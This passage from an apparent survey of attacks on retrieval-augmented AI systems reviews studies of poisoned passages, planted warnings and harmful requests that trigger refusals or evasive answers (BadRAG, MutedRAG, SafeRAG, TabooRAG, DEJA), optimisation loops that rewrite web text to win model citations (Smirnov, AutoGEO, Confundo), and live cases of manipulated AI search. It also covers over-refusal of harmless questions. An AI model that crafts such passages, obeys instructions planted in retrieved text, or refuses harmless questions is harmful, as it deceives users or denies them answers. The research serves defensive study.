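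*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers transformed the same retrieved documents in different ways, some with a language model and some without. Accuracy depended on whether the transformed text kept the answer. For three generators, methods that kept the answer without using a language model came within one or two points of the accuracy achieved with summaries by Google's Gemma. Some generators seemed to favour text by a model of their own family, but generators from other families favoured the same text.

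### Preferences in other tasks

Models show a clearer preference for machine-written text when they choose between the things it describes. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave models two listings for the same product or two abstracts for the same paper, one written by a person and one by a language model, and had them pick one. GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions in 87% to 88% of cases. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's descriptions in 89% to 90% of cases but its own in only 70% to 74%. If models favoured text mainly because they had written it, GPT-3.5 should have favoured its own most.

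Better writing may explain some of this preference, so Laurito and colleagues also asked research assistants to choose without knowing who had written what. The assistants chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 28% of the time but its abstracts 60% of the time. For products, the models responded to something the assistants did not find persuasive. GPT-4's abstracts may have been better than the human ones, although most of the models chose them more often than the assistants did. Laurito and colleagues call the human comparison preliminary because it was small and did not involve real customers.

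In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model reviewed 100 human-written research papers and machine-written papers on the same topics. The machine-written paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%, a preference that human reviewers did not share. However, the papers differed in much more than style. The model that wrote the machine-written papers predicted their experimental results instead of running the experiments, so it could make the results as tidy as it liked.

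Choosing a product or scoring a paper is closer to judging than to answering a factual question, and the paraphrase tests suggest that style matters much less when a generator only has to find an answer. Deciding which of two cameras to buy involves both tasks, so machine-written prose might help a planted review more there than it would for a purely factual question.

### The comparison that attack studies lack

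In most attack studies, a model wrote the false passages and people wrote the true ones. The attack's success rate therefore combines any effect of machine style with the effects of a direct answer, a complete account and any endorsements in the passage. Adding more questions or generators of the same kind can't separate these effects.

Comparing the two versions of CorruptRAG is only a rough test of whether machine-written prose helps, because they also differ in content. With GPT-4o, the fixed template did slightly better than the model's rewrite, so the attack can succeed without machine-written prose.

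A proper control would need people to write poisoned passages from the same brief as the model, with the same question, false answer, supporting details and length. Researchers could then compare four versions of each false claim: one by the generator itself, one by another model, one by a person working from the brief, and an existing human-written passage with the false answer substituted. If A is the adoption rate of each version,

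$$A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{existing}} = (A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{other}}) + (A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{person}}) + (A_{\text{person}} - A_{\text{existing}})$$

The first bracket measures a preference for the generator's own text, the second a preference for machine-written text in general, and the third the benefit of writing for the question. Suppose the four rates were 60%, 58%, 56% and 30%. The model's passage would beat the existing one by 30 percentage points, with 26 coming from writing for the question and four from authorship.

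The researchers would have to put the passages directly into the prompt and rotate their positions among the same genuine passages. They would also need machine-written versions of the genuine passages, in case a poisoned passage gains an advantage by standing out. Independent readers should check that the versions by people and models are equally clear, or comparing them would measure clarity as well as style.

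The test would have to be larger than most attack studies, which often use 100 questions per dataset. At the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding a real effect, detecting a five-point difference between adoption rates near 50% takes about 1,600 questions per version if each version has its own questions. Using the same questions for every version would reduce that number.

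## Signs of danger that make a model withhold an answer

The cues described so far help an attacker replace a true answer with a false one. In a blocking attack, a planted passage can instead make a harmless question look dangerous, so that the model refuses to answer. For the question about the *Mission: Impossible* theme, the passage might be a notice that a court has barred anyone from naming the composer because of threats against his family.

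This kind of passage is harder to counter than a false claim because it is consistent with genuine articles that credit Lalo Schifrin with the theme. Even if the retriever returns several accurate passages, none is likely to state that the composer's name is safe to print.

### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Some over-refusal is hard to avoid, because the model cannot be certain what will follow from its answer. Let p be the chance that answering does harm, and suppose that a harmful answer is L times as bad as a needless refusal. Refusing then has the lower expected cost when

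$$pL > 1-p, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If a harmful answer is treated as 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless question, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 5%. If developers raise that ratio to 49, the threshold falls to 2%, so the model gives fewer harmful answers but refuses more harmless questions. Safety training involves this trade-off whether or not a model calculates anything like it.

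A blocking attack raises the apparent probability of harm, p, without changing the model's threshold for withholding an answer. If a question has a 1% chance of harm, the planted passage has to multiply the odds of harm by about five to reach a 5% threshold, but only by about two to reach a 2% threshold. A more cautious model is therefore easier to block, other things being equal.

Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which sensitive material in the context, such as religious texts, also led models to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). That research measured models' reactions to existing text, whereas blocking attacks use text written to cause refusals.

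### Planted requests and false warnings

*BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presented an early attack of this kind, called "Alignment as an Attack". The attacker knows the retriever's parameters and tunes passages so that the retriever selects them only for questions on a chosen topic, such as a particular politician. With ten planted passages, retrieval succeeded 98.2% of the time. Those ten made up 0.04% of the corpus, which implies a corpus of only about 25,000 passages. GPT-4's refusal rate on the targeted questions rose from 0.01% to 74.6%.

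The second attack, "Selective-Fact as an Attack", changes the tone of an answer instead of blocking it. The planted passages are true but one-sided, and they raised the share of negative responses about the topic from 0.22% to 72%. A model trained to reject abusive or invented material is unlikely to ignore these passages, because they are neither.

MutedRAG, which Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, is cruder. The attacker plants a plainly harmful request, with an instruction to deal with it instead of the user's question. The model refuses the request, so the user gets no answer. Suo and colleagues tested eight models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The black-box version blocked answers to 65% to 97% of HotpotQA questions, 25% to 69% of Natural Questions and 25% to 65% of MS MARCO questions. GPT-4 resisted the attack fairly well on Natural Questions.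 The retriever selected the planted text for about 95% of those questions, but GPT-4 refused in only 27% of those cases.

In a sense, the refusals in MutedRAG are correct, because the planted request is harmful. The model's mistake is to treat text in a retrieved document as if the user had written it. Developers can correct that mistake without making models less cautious.

In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) connected the danger to the user's own question. Their attacker plants a false safety warning that the other retrieved passages are badly distorted and that the model should decline to answer. They argue that filters and generators prioritize such warnings because the warnings seem well intentioned. In their tests, a filter meant to remove unhelpful passages made almost no difference.

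Liang and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on 100 questions about Chinese news stories. By default, the generator received two passages, one of them planted, so the planted passage competed with only one other. Across all four attacks, smaller models were safer than DeepSeek and the GPT models, and the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan model did particularly well against the false warnings. Liang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more sensitive to such attacks. But stronger models also follow instructions more reliably, which could explain their weaker results against the false warning, since it contains an instruction.

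Later tests by Li and colleagues show how much the pretext matters. MutedRAG and the false warning both give the model an instruction, and on HotpotQA with GPT-5.2 as the generator, the retriever selected both kinds of passage every time. MutedRAG blocked 4.6% of the questions, while the false warning blocked 87.7%. A newer model can evidently ignore an irrelevant command and still follow one that looks like a precaution about the question it was asked.

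### Risk without instructions

In TabooRAG, the attack by Li and colleagues, a language model writes a document that links the subject of the question to some danger in discussing it. This is meant to make the generator refuse without an instruction to do so. The dangers fall into three groups that developers' safety policies commonly cover: physical harm, social bias, and compliance risks such as breaches of privacy or law. The document reads like an encyclopedia entry or a legal record and cites invented files or events with recent dates.

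The attacker tests each draft alongside made-up competing passages. If a surrogate retriever doesn't rank the draft highly, or a surrogate model doesn't refuse to answer the question, the writing model tries again. The attacker also keeps a library of approaches that have worked and consults it for similar questions. Without the library, the success rate against GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions fell from 76% to 46%.

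Li and colleagues tested nine models on 200 questions from each of Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question and five retrieved passages. GPT-5.2 wrote the planted passages, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the surrogate. GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 questions as unrelated to sensitive subjects. It also judged which responses were refusals, and people who checked 17,300 of these judgments disagreed with fewer than 1%.

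The table shows how often, in per cent, each attack stopped four of the models from answering on Natural Questions, before and after a filter screened the planted passages. The filter, Meta's Prompt-Guard, is a small classifier that looks for injected instructions. The researchers adapted PoisonedRAG and AuthChain to produce refusals instead of false answers, and PoisonedRAG still used five passages per question.

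| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | 61.6 → 60.5 | 69.6 → 66.1 | 64.4 → 60.0 | 76.3 → 73.1 |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 45.6 → 40.1 | 39.4 → 23.2 | 48.8 → 30.2 | 42.8 → 28.7 |
| AuthChain, adapted | 37.4 → 32.7 | 40.7 → 27.5 | 24.6 → 17.7 | 26.1 → 21.5 |
| False safety warning | 40.8 → 6.8 | 38.4 → 2.9 | 35.0 → 4.9 | 25.0 → 0.0 |
| Shafran and colleagues' attack | 63.7 → 5.8 | 49.4 → 10.4 | 27.6 → 5.7 | 21.5 → 5.0 |
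| MutedRAG | 74.8 → 12.2 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 11.4 → 4.9 | 5.6 → 0.0 |

MutedRAG blocked answers from Llama-3-8B 74.8% of the time, but from GPT-5.2 only 5.6% of the time. The newer Ministral-3-8B is about as small as the Llama model and was blocked only 8.7% of the time, so size doesn't explain the drop. More recent training seems to have taught models to ignore irrelevant commands in documents. That training didn't protect them against TabooRAG, which worked better on GPT-5.2 than on Llama-3-8B.

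With the filter, TabooRAG had the highest success rate in all 27 combinations of model and dataset. It averaged 62.1%, compared with 37.1% for the best rival in each combination. Without the filter, the averages were 66% and 61%. This gap was smaller mainly because the false safety warning blocked 82% to 99% of HotpotQA questions. TabooRAG's lead therefore comes largely from causing refusals without the instructions that filters look for.

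TabooRAG also used two of the nine models to make the passages, GPT-5.2 as the writer and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the surrogate. Across the three datasets, it blocked answers from these two models 79% of the time on average, and from the other seven 63% of the time. The 63% figure is a better estimate of how often the attack blocks a model that wasn't used to prepare it.

The GPT-5.2 results also rest on fewer questions than the design suggests, because Li and colleagues excluded questions that a model failed to answer without an attack. Their figures imply that GPT-5.2 answered about 108 of the 200 Natural Questions and 65 of the 200 HotpotQA questions. The 94.5% success rate on HotpotQA therefore means that the attack kept the system from answering most of the one-third of questions it could answer without an attack.

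### Whether the models refuse out of caution

A model may withhold an answer because the text contains signs of danger or because the information it needs is missing. The planted passage takes one of five places in the retrieved text and can displace the passage containing the answer. To rule out missing information as the cause, Li and colleagues added every known passage containing the answer to the retrieved text for Natural Questions. TabooRAG still blocked 53% to 78% of questions, depending on the model, and its rate against GPT-5.2 did not fall. The rate for the adapted PoisonedRAG, which works mostly by displacing genuine passages, fell to between 4% and 12%. This is the best evidence that accurate passages do little to counter a warning about risk.

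The prompt was another complication because it told the models to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer, and the researchers counted that reply as a refusal. They took 212 such replies to attacked questions, removed the instruction and ran the questions again. In 206 cases the model refused explicitly. They conclude that most of the original replies were safety refusals worded differently. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but a model that had found no usable answer would also have had to decline in some other way once the instruction was removed.

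Li and colleagues also looked for signs of refusal inside five open models. They first estimated a direction in each model's activations that separates prompts it refuses from prompts it answers. They then measured how far a given prompt x lies along that direction:

$$p_x = (h_x - \bar{h}_0) \cdot v$$

Here h_x is the model's activation at the last token of the prompt, h̄₀ is the average activation for prompts that the model neither clearly refuses nor clearly answers, and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The researchers calibrated each model's scores on plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests. In all five models, many prompts with a TabooRAG passage scored on the harmful side of the boundary. Prompts with MutedRAG's commands or the false safety warnings also scored on the harmful side in Llama-3-8B, but moved towards the harmless side in the newer models.

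This matches the models' behaviour but doesn't show what causes it. A document about threats and court orders might score highly because of its subject, even if the score doesn't lead to the refusal. A stronger test would be to subtract the direction and check whether the model then answers. Gupta and Gupta ran a similar test on reliance on context.

Li and colleagues report that a safety-focused system prompt increased TabooRAG's success against several models, as would be expected if caution causes the refusals. For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, the rate rose from 62% to 81%. But it fell for five of the nine models, and the average stayed at about 68%. The effect may vary because some models apply the added caution to suspicious documents and others to the user's question.

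### Whether models share criteria for refusing

An attacker who cannot query the target model needs passages that work on models they were not written for. Li and colleagues developed passages against each of the nine models and tested every set on all nine, using Natural Questions. On average, the passages blocked the model they were developed against 71% of the time and the other models 63% of the time.

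Passages developed against Llama-3-8B transferred better to other models than those developed against GPT-5.2, the strongest surrogate. The Llama-3-8B passages blocked the other eight models 72% of the time on average, including GPT-5.2 at 83%. The GPT-5.2 passages blocked GPT-5.2 itself 91% of the time but the others only 60%. GPT-5.2's refusals during development may have depended on features that don't affect other models.

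Li and colleagues explain the transfer by what they call alignment homogeneity: developers train models to avoid much the same dangers, so the models end up with similar criteria for refusing. To test this, they examined 200 questions for which they had a usable result from all nine models, and counted how many models each planted passage blocked. If the models reacted independently, the variance of that count C would equal the sum of the variances for the individual models, so they computed

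$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\sum_{m=1}^{9} p_m(1-p_m)}$$

where p_m is the share of questions on which the attack blocked model m. Independent models would give a ratio of about 1. Nine models with equal success rates that always agreed would give 9. The observed value was 3.2, so the models tended to refuse the same questions but also disagreed often.

Models from different families also tended to refuse the same questions. The researchers paired a question that a given model refused with one that it answered, then compared the share of models from other families that refused each. The question the model refused had the higher share about 80% of the time. Using the words in the question and the planted passage to identify the refused question worked no better than chance, at least within a single dataset and model.

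These results show that the models are vulnerable to the same passages, but shared safety criteria are only one possible reason. Some planted passages may have been better written than others, or the genuine passages for some questions may have been so weak that every model was already likely to withhold an answer. Either would make the successes overlap, and the analysis of words would not detect it. Researchers could check by running the same calculation on an attack that promotes false answers, such as the original PoisonedRAG. If its successes overlapped just as much, we could infer little about refusals from the overlap. A more direct test, which Li and colleagues did not run, would compare a model with a version that had not been through safety training.

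The kinds of danger that worked give some support to the idea that models share criteria for withholding answers. On MS MARCO, which has many medical and how-to questions, successful passages relied mostly on physical harm. On HotpotQA, which has more questions about people and organisations, compliance risks such as privacy were more common. The mix was much the same whichever model the researchers attacked, though they made this comparison only on MS MARCO. The writing model chose which dangers to try, so its tendencies may explain part of the similarity.

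Success also depended on which model wrote the passages. When Qwen3-32B wrote them instead of GPT-5.2, the average success rate fell from 74% to 62% against GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 64% against DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 was probably better at finding arguments that work on the stronger models. A preference for its own text could explain the drop against GPT-5.2, but not the drop against DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote neither set of passages.

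### What the invented details do

TabooRAG's documents contain many specific details, such as a file name or the date of an incident. Li and colleagues removed these details to see how much they contribute to the attack, again using GPT-5.2 and Natural Questions. In this test, a classifier screened each planted passage for plausibility before it could enter the corpus. The last column of the table divides the attack's success rate by the share of passages that passed the screen. All figures are percentages.

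| Version of the passage | Passed the screen | Attack success | Success among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.3 | 75.0 | 78 |
| Without the prescribed style | 89.8 | 69.4 | 77 |
| Without dates | 93.5 | 67.6 | 72 |
| Without any credibility details | 14.8 | 11.1 | 75 |

Removing all the details cut the attack's success from 75.0% to 11.1%, and Li and colleagues call the details essential. But nearly all of that drop came from passages failing the classifier's screen. The few passages without details that passed made GPT-5.2 withhold an answer about as often as the complete ones did, so the details may mainly help passages get past the classifier and have little effect on the generator.

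The evidence for this alternative is also weak. With about 108 usable questions, a pass rate of 14.8% means only 16 passages passed the screen, and 12 of those succeeded. The 16 may also have been unusually convincing in other ways. Running the plain passages without the screen would settle the question.

The researchers give more weight to dates because removing them lowered the success rate while most passages still passed. Among the passages that passed, the difference is six percentage points, or about six questions, which could easily be chance.

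### Evasive answers instead of refusals

A soft failure is harder for the user to notice than a refusal, because the model replies fluently and stays on the subject but never commits to an answer. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents DEJA, an attack designed to cause soft failures. The attacker plants passages that create doubt, for example by claiming that sources conflict, that the matter is one of opinion or that the answer depends on missing details. As in TabooRAG, a language model writes the passages and revises them based on how a test system responds.

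In one example, a user asks where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. The attacked system still mentions Bass Lake, the right answer, but lists it among invented alternatives and stresses that the records are inconsistent. A string match for the correct answer would count this reply as correct, and a check for refusals would not flag it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 mini rate each reply's usefulness from 1 to 5, based on whether it solves the user's problem, how specific its facts are and how much of it is padding. Replies below 2 count as hard failures, which are mostly open refusals, and replies from 2 to 3.5 count as soft failures. The *Great Outdoors* reply scored 2.8, compared with 5 without the attack. They kept only questions on which the unattacked system scored at least 4. They also let the retriever return one extra passage so that the planted text did not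 displace genuine evidence.

The tests used up to 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA, a set of questions about finance. With two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, DEJA caused soft failures on 80% to 98% of questions and hard failures on no more than 15%. Its advantage over PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same goal, was smaller on the finance questions than on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG caused soft failures on 69% to 84% of the finance questions, probably because financial questions tend to get cautious answers anyway. On Natural Questions, DEJA caused soft failures on 82% to 92% of questions, compared with 37% to 65% for PoisonedRAG.

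Two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, were more resistant than the older ones, giving evasive answers on only 53% to 54% of Natural Questions and 41% to 44% of HotpotQA questions. Llama-3-8B, also newer, gave evasive answers about as often as the older models. Passages developed against Llama-2-7B also worked on commercial models, causing soft failures 67% of the time in GPT-4.1 mini, 71% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

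Scoring is harder here than for refusals, because telling a careful answer from an evasive one requires judgement. Four graduate students rated 50 replies per dataset, and their scores correlated with GPT-4.1 mini's at about 0.8. But GPT-4.1 mini was also used to guide the writing of the passages, so they may have been fitted to its particular standards. When other models rated replies to Natural Questions, the rate of soft failures was 81% to 89%, compared with 91% for GPT-4.1 mini. The effect is therefore real, though its measured size depends somewhat on the judge.

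Zhang and colleagues attribute soft failures to safety training, which they believe teaches models to hedge when they are uncertain. A simpler explanation is that the model is summarising its sources accurately. One retrieved passage may state that the records conflict, and the model then reports a conflict, as Perplexity did when Choi and colleagues asked about a rare frog. The reply is unhelpful because the passage is false, which the model may have no way to detect. DEJA was not tested on models without safety training, so its results cannot show whether the evasion comes from excessive caution or from ordinary reliance on the retrieved text.

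## Learning what a model selects by rewriting and testing

An attacker, or an ordinary website owner, can find wording that works without first deciding which cues to use. A rewriter, usually a small language model, proposes a new version of a text. A second model then chooses between that version and competing texts, and training makes the rewriter more likely to produce the kind of version that the second model chooses. If t is the original text, q the question and C the competing texts, the rewriter π produces new versions t′, and training tries to maximise

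$$\mathbb{E}_{t' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid t,\, q,\, C)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[t' \in S(q,\; C \cup \{t'\})\big]\Big]$$

S is the set of texts that the second model selects, so the whole expression is the share of rewrites it selects. Preference training works much the same way, except that the reward usually comes from people's choices.

Several of the attacks described earlier also test drafts on a model, but their designers had already chosen the cue, such as a sign of danger. Yang and colleagues came closer to this approach when they used judges' scores to choose edits. A rewriter that learns from selections alone can find cues that nobody has thought of. But its output doesn't explain why a version worked, and it isn't rewarded for making true statements unless someone adds a term for that.

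### Consistent choices in search overviews

Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, applied the method to the AI-written summaries that search engines show with their results. In a simplified version of such a system, a model received a shopping query and seven to ten real search results, each with a web address, a title and a snippet (the short extract shown under the title). The model had to pick the three most relevant results.

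Smirnov first checked whether the model's picks were consistent by running the selection seven times for each of 90 queries. The first run was a baseline, and each of the other six changed one thing: more random sampling, shuffled results, shuffled web addresses, a slightly different prompt, a very different prompt, or another model. For 48 queries, at least one snippet was among the three picks in all seven runs.

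If the model picked at random from seven snippets, each would have a 3/7 chance of selection per run. The expected number of queries with such a snippet would then be about

$$90 \times 7 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^{7} \approx 1.7$$

With ten snippets per query it would be only 0.2, so random choice can't explain the result. A second count is weaker evidence. Thirty queries had two or more snippets that the model never picked, but random choice would produce about 16 such queries if each had ten snippets.

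Even when chance is ruled out, a model may favor some results because they are more relevant, not because it is biased. Smirnov argues that most results were relevant and gives the example of a search for $10 Starbucks gift cards. The model always picked the Best Buy snippet and one from Amazon, both of which offered packs of $10 cards. It never picked Walmart's, which mostly described a general category page, and it only twice picked Starbucks' own, which mostly described the page's image carousels. Smirnov takes this as a preference for resellers over the brand's own site, but a person looking for $10 cards might well have made the same choices.

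The order of the results is another possible explanation, since only one of the seven runs shuffled them. A model that always picked the first three results would have produced a snippet with a perfect record for about 64 to 80 of the 90 queries. In a later test, moving the snippets between results changed the picks of GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini more than shuffling the results did, which suggests that order was not the main influence on those two models.

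### What Smirnov's rewriter learned

Smirnov then trained a small version of Google's Gemma 3 to rewrite one snippet per query, leaving the title and web address unchanged. In the first attempt, which failed, the rewriter was given only the snippet it was supposed to improve. Training began to work once Smirnov also included the competing snippets. Smirnov concludes that a model's preferences are comparative, so a snippet needs an advantage over the others on the list.

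The rewriter may also have needed the competing snippets as a source of facts. The model never picked Walmart's gift-card snippet until the rewriter changed it. One new version added details from two competitors' snippets, stating that customers could redeem the cards at most locations and that the cards had no value until activated. After the failed attempt, Smirnov had also dropped an early training stage and added an instruction, so access to the competing snippets may not be the only reason for the improvement.

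Smirnov's other main finding is that, without the penalty for long snippets, the rewriter learned to make its snippet longer than the others. This may reflect a preference for length itself, although a longer snippet also has room for more facts. Smirnov treats the extra length as a loophole, because real search engines limit how long a snippet can be.

Smirnov tested the trained rewriter on 90 new queries, with variations like those in the first experiment, and concludes that rewriting can make a model more likely to cite a snippet in most cases. Of the four models tried, training succeeded against GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano but failed against GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's picks depended more on the web address than on the snippet, which Smirnov suggests is why training failed, though the training method may also have been too weak.

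Smirnov also tried to get harmful or irrelevant claims into the overview in three ways:

- **Poisoning the target snippet before rewriting.** This failed because the rewriter ignored the planted text and drew on the competing snippets.
- **Poisoning the title and rewriting only the snippet.** This failed because the model did not pick the result.
- **Poisoning a competing snippet.** This worked. In a search for watch straps, the planted snippet advertised that buyers could tie people up with them. The rewriter copied the claim into the target snippet, and the model cited it.

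Smirnov describes these tests as very limited. The third test suggests a risk to honest users of such tools, who could end up publishing a false claim that someone else planted. It also adds to the evidence that the rewriter was copying content as well as improving style.

### Rewriting web pages for visibility

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is marketers' name for changing web content so that AI search systems use or cite it more. Early GEO research tested changes that people had chosen in advance, such as adding quotations. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoGEO, a system that instead learns rules for rewriting content from a model's behaviour. It finds pairs of documents that an AI search engine used to very different degrees in the same answer. A language model explains each difference,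 and further steps merge thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules. A large model can then rewrite pages to follow the rules, or a small one can be trained to do so, with visibility in the search engine's answers as part of its reward.

Visibility here is a page's share of the answer, based on how much of the text cites the page and how early those citations appear. Each answer drew on five documents, so the average share is about 20%. The table shows this share as a percentage, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writing the answers.

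| Change to the page | Shopping questions | General questions | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Repeating keywords | 19.2 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Citing sources | 18.8 | 21.5 | 21.1 |
| Adding quotations | 22.0 | 23.1 | 24.8 |
| Improving fluency | 23.0 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| AutoGEO, small model | 25.3 | 27.1 | 38.5 |
| AutoGEO, large model | 34.1 | 34.9 | 43.8 |

AutoGEO's rules raised visibility far more than any single hand-picked change. One common rule is to cover every key aspect of a topic, which gives the model more material to cite. A page can therefore become more visible without becoming more persuasive on a disputed point. These visibility shares are also not comparable with adoption rates.

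The rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude models overlapped by 79% to 84%, which suggests that the models use similar kinds of text. Some of the overlap could come from the language models that explained the differences, since they may have their own learned preferences about writing. The rules for shopping questions overlapped by only 35% to 40% with those for the other two sets, so the subject mattered more than the model.

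Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, used a more direct loop, in which a language model added text to a product's description, checked the new ranking and revised the text. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 lists of ten Amazon products and tried to promote the last one. Without the added text, the last product never reached the top five, because the models largely kept the order they were given. With the most effective kind of text, it reached the top five in 91.4% of cases and first place in 80.3%. The researchers supplied the lists themselves, so these figures don't measure how hard it is to get a product into live search results.

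GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to text that reasoned through the choice, while Gemini and Grok responded more to text written like customer reviews, which described purchases nobody had made.

### A trained generator of false passages

*Confundo* uses the same kind of training to teach a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write poisoned passages. The reward favors passages that resemble the question, make a surrogate model give the false answer, keep working when the user rephrases the question or software splits the passage, and read fluently.

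The researchers tested Confundo on questions about the Harry Potter books, using a Llama-3-8B generator that received three retrieved chunks. The attack succeeded on 88% of questions, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the best of the rival methods. Its passages were also shorter, averaging 31 words to AuthChain's 115. Rephrasing the questions reduced Confundo's success rate by about 7% and the other attacks' rates by 40% to 50%. Confundo also succeeded 86% to 92% of the time on models not used in its training, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

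Training seems to have led the generator to the same plain, repeated answer that worked best for Li, Zhou and colleagues. In a printed example about which team has the ball, the passage states the false answer three times in 20 words and adds no evidence or endorsement. The training also carried over to other subjects. A generator trained on the Harry Potter questions succeeded on 78% of questions about news articles, close to the 83% it achieved when trained on those questions.

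It is harder to tell how much the training improved adoption. When the researchers removed the reward for retrieval, the retriever selected 66% of passages and the attack succeeded on 61% of questions, which implies the model still adopted about nine in ten of the passages it received. When they removed the reward for producing the false answer, retrieval fell to 5%, so too few passages reached the model to show what that reward contributed.

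### Sellers who compete for the same answer

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, studied preference manipulation attacks, their term for sellers' attempts to influence a model's choice between products. They built web pages for invented cameras, books and news sites, then asked two live services, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to search those pages and recommend something.

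Bing recommended an invented camera with an attack on its page 2.5 times as often as a similar camera without one. Against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the attack raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34% to 59%, slightly above the real cameras' 58%. Most of these pages contained hidden instructions, so the results are mainly evidence about prompt injection. Some attacks worked without instructions. Wildly exaggerated claims in the descriptions of plugins (add-on tools that a chatbot can choose to use) made models choose those plugins more often, while ordinary praise did not.

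The attack also worked better when its wording closely matched the user's request. The attacker's camera was then the only product mentioned in 36% of answers, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. Nestaas and colleagues connect this to the finding by Wan and colleagues that models favour text relevant to the question.

They also found a prisoner's dilemma. With four competing products, each seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did. But when several attacked at once, the models recommended all the products less often than when nobody attacked. Claude 3 Opus, which they used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything. GEO creates a milder version of this problem. Because five pages share one answer, a page that AutoGEO promotes takes space from the other four, so their owners have a reason to use AutoGEO too.

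### Where marketing ends and deception begins

One view is that writing for AI search is ordinary marketing. Search engines have long encouraged website owners to use the words people search for, and Nestaas and colleagues point out that a ban on persuasive matching would contradict that advice. Rewriting can also help readers. Wu and colleagues found that with Gemini, AutoGEO slightly improved the clarity and insight of answers to research questions, while two attacks modelled on those of Nestaas and colleagues slightly reduced both. AutoGEO also raised visibility more, to 44% compared with 31% for the attacks. Jin and colleagues also argue from fairness, since models tend to keep the search engine's order, which leaves small businesses at the bottom of the list with little chance of a recommendation however good their products are.

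The opposing view is that users expect an AI system to compare products on their merits, and text tuned to the system's choices undermines that comparison even if it is true. A shopper can be skeptical of an advertisement, but can't easily tell when a recommendation came from a page written to produce it. The benefits to readers also vary. With Claude 3 Haiku, AutoGEO lowered precision, a measure of how faithful answers are to their sources, from 97% to 85% on research questions and from 83% to 79% on general ones.

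The clearest distinction is between presenting true information well and inventing information. A page that lists a camera's real features in the order buyers ask about them is marketing, even if a model chose the order. Invented reviews and instructions hidden from human readers are deceptive. This distinction is hard to enforce because someone has to check the facts, and a loop that rewards only selection will produce false claims whenever they work better. Developers of rewriting tools can add a reward for preserving the original meaning, as AutoGEO did for its small model. This didn't reduce visibility, which was 38.5% with the reward and 37.8% without it. Smirnov left out a similar term because it slowed training. Neither term would help if the original page were false.

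*Confundo* includes a harder case, in which a website owner hides false text in a page to stop others from copying it into their RAG systems. In a test with an invented academic's homepage, a system could answer 40 questions from the original page but only two from the protected one. The owner may have good reason to resist unauthorised copying, but the false text misleads the system's users, who did not copy anything.

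### Cases from live AI search

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain used a personal website to publish a page ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. The contest it described never took place. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini copied the page almost word for word, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim.

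A lack of competing sources is the best explanation. Gizmodo noted that there was no measurable search interest in the subject, so a single page could dominate it. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival ranking, the AI system she was trying to influence still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including a BBC article that called it false. Google and ChatGPT later stopped presenting the ranking as fact. Germain's page answered the question directly, but nobody tested whether a less direct page would have failed.

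The commercial examples that Germain found are harder to explain this way. Google's answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts drew on press releases promoting the companies those answers ranked highly. An AI system also repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. Other sources on these subjects surely exist, so the promotional pages must have had some advantage in retrieval, wording or both, but the reports don't show which.

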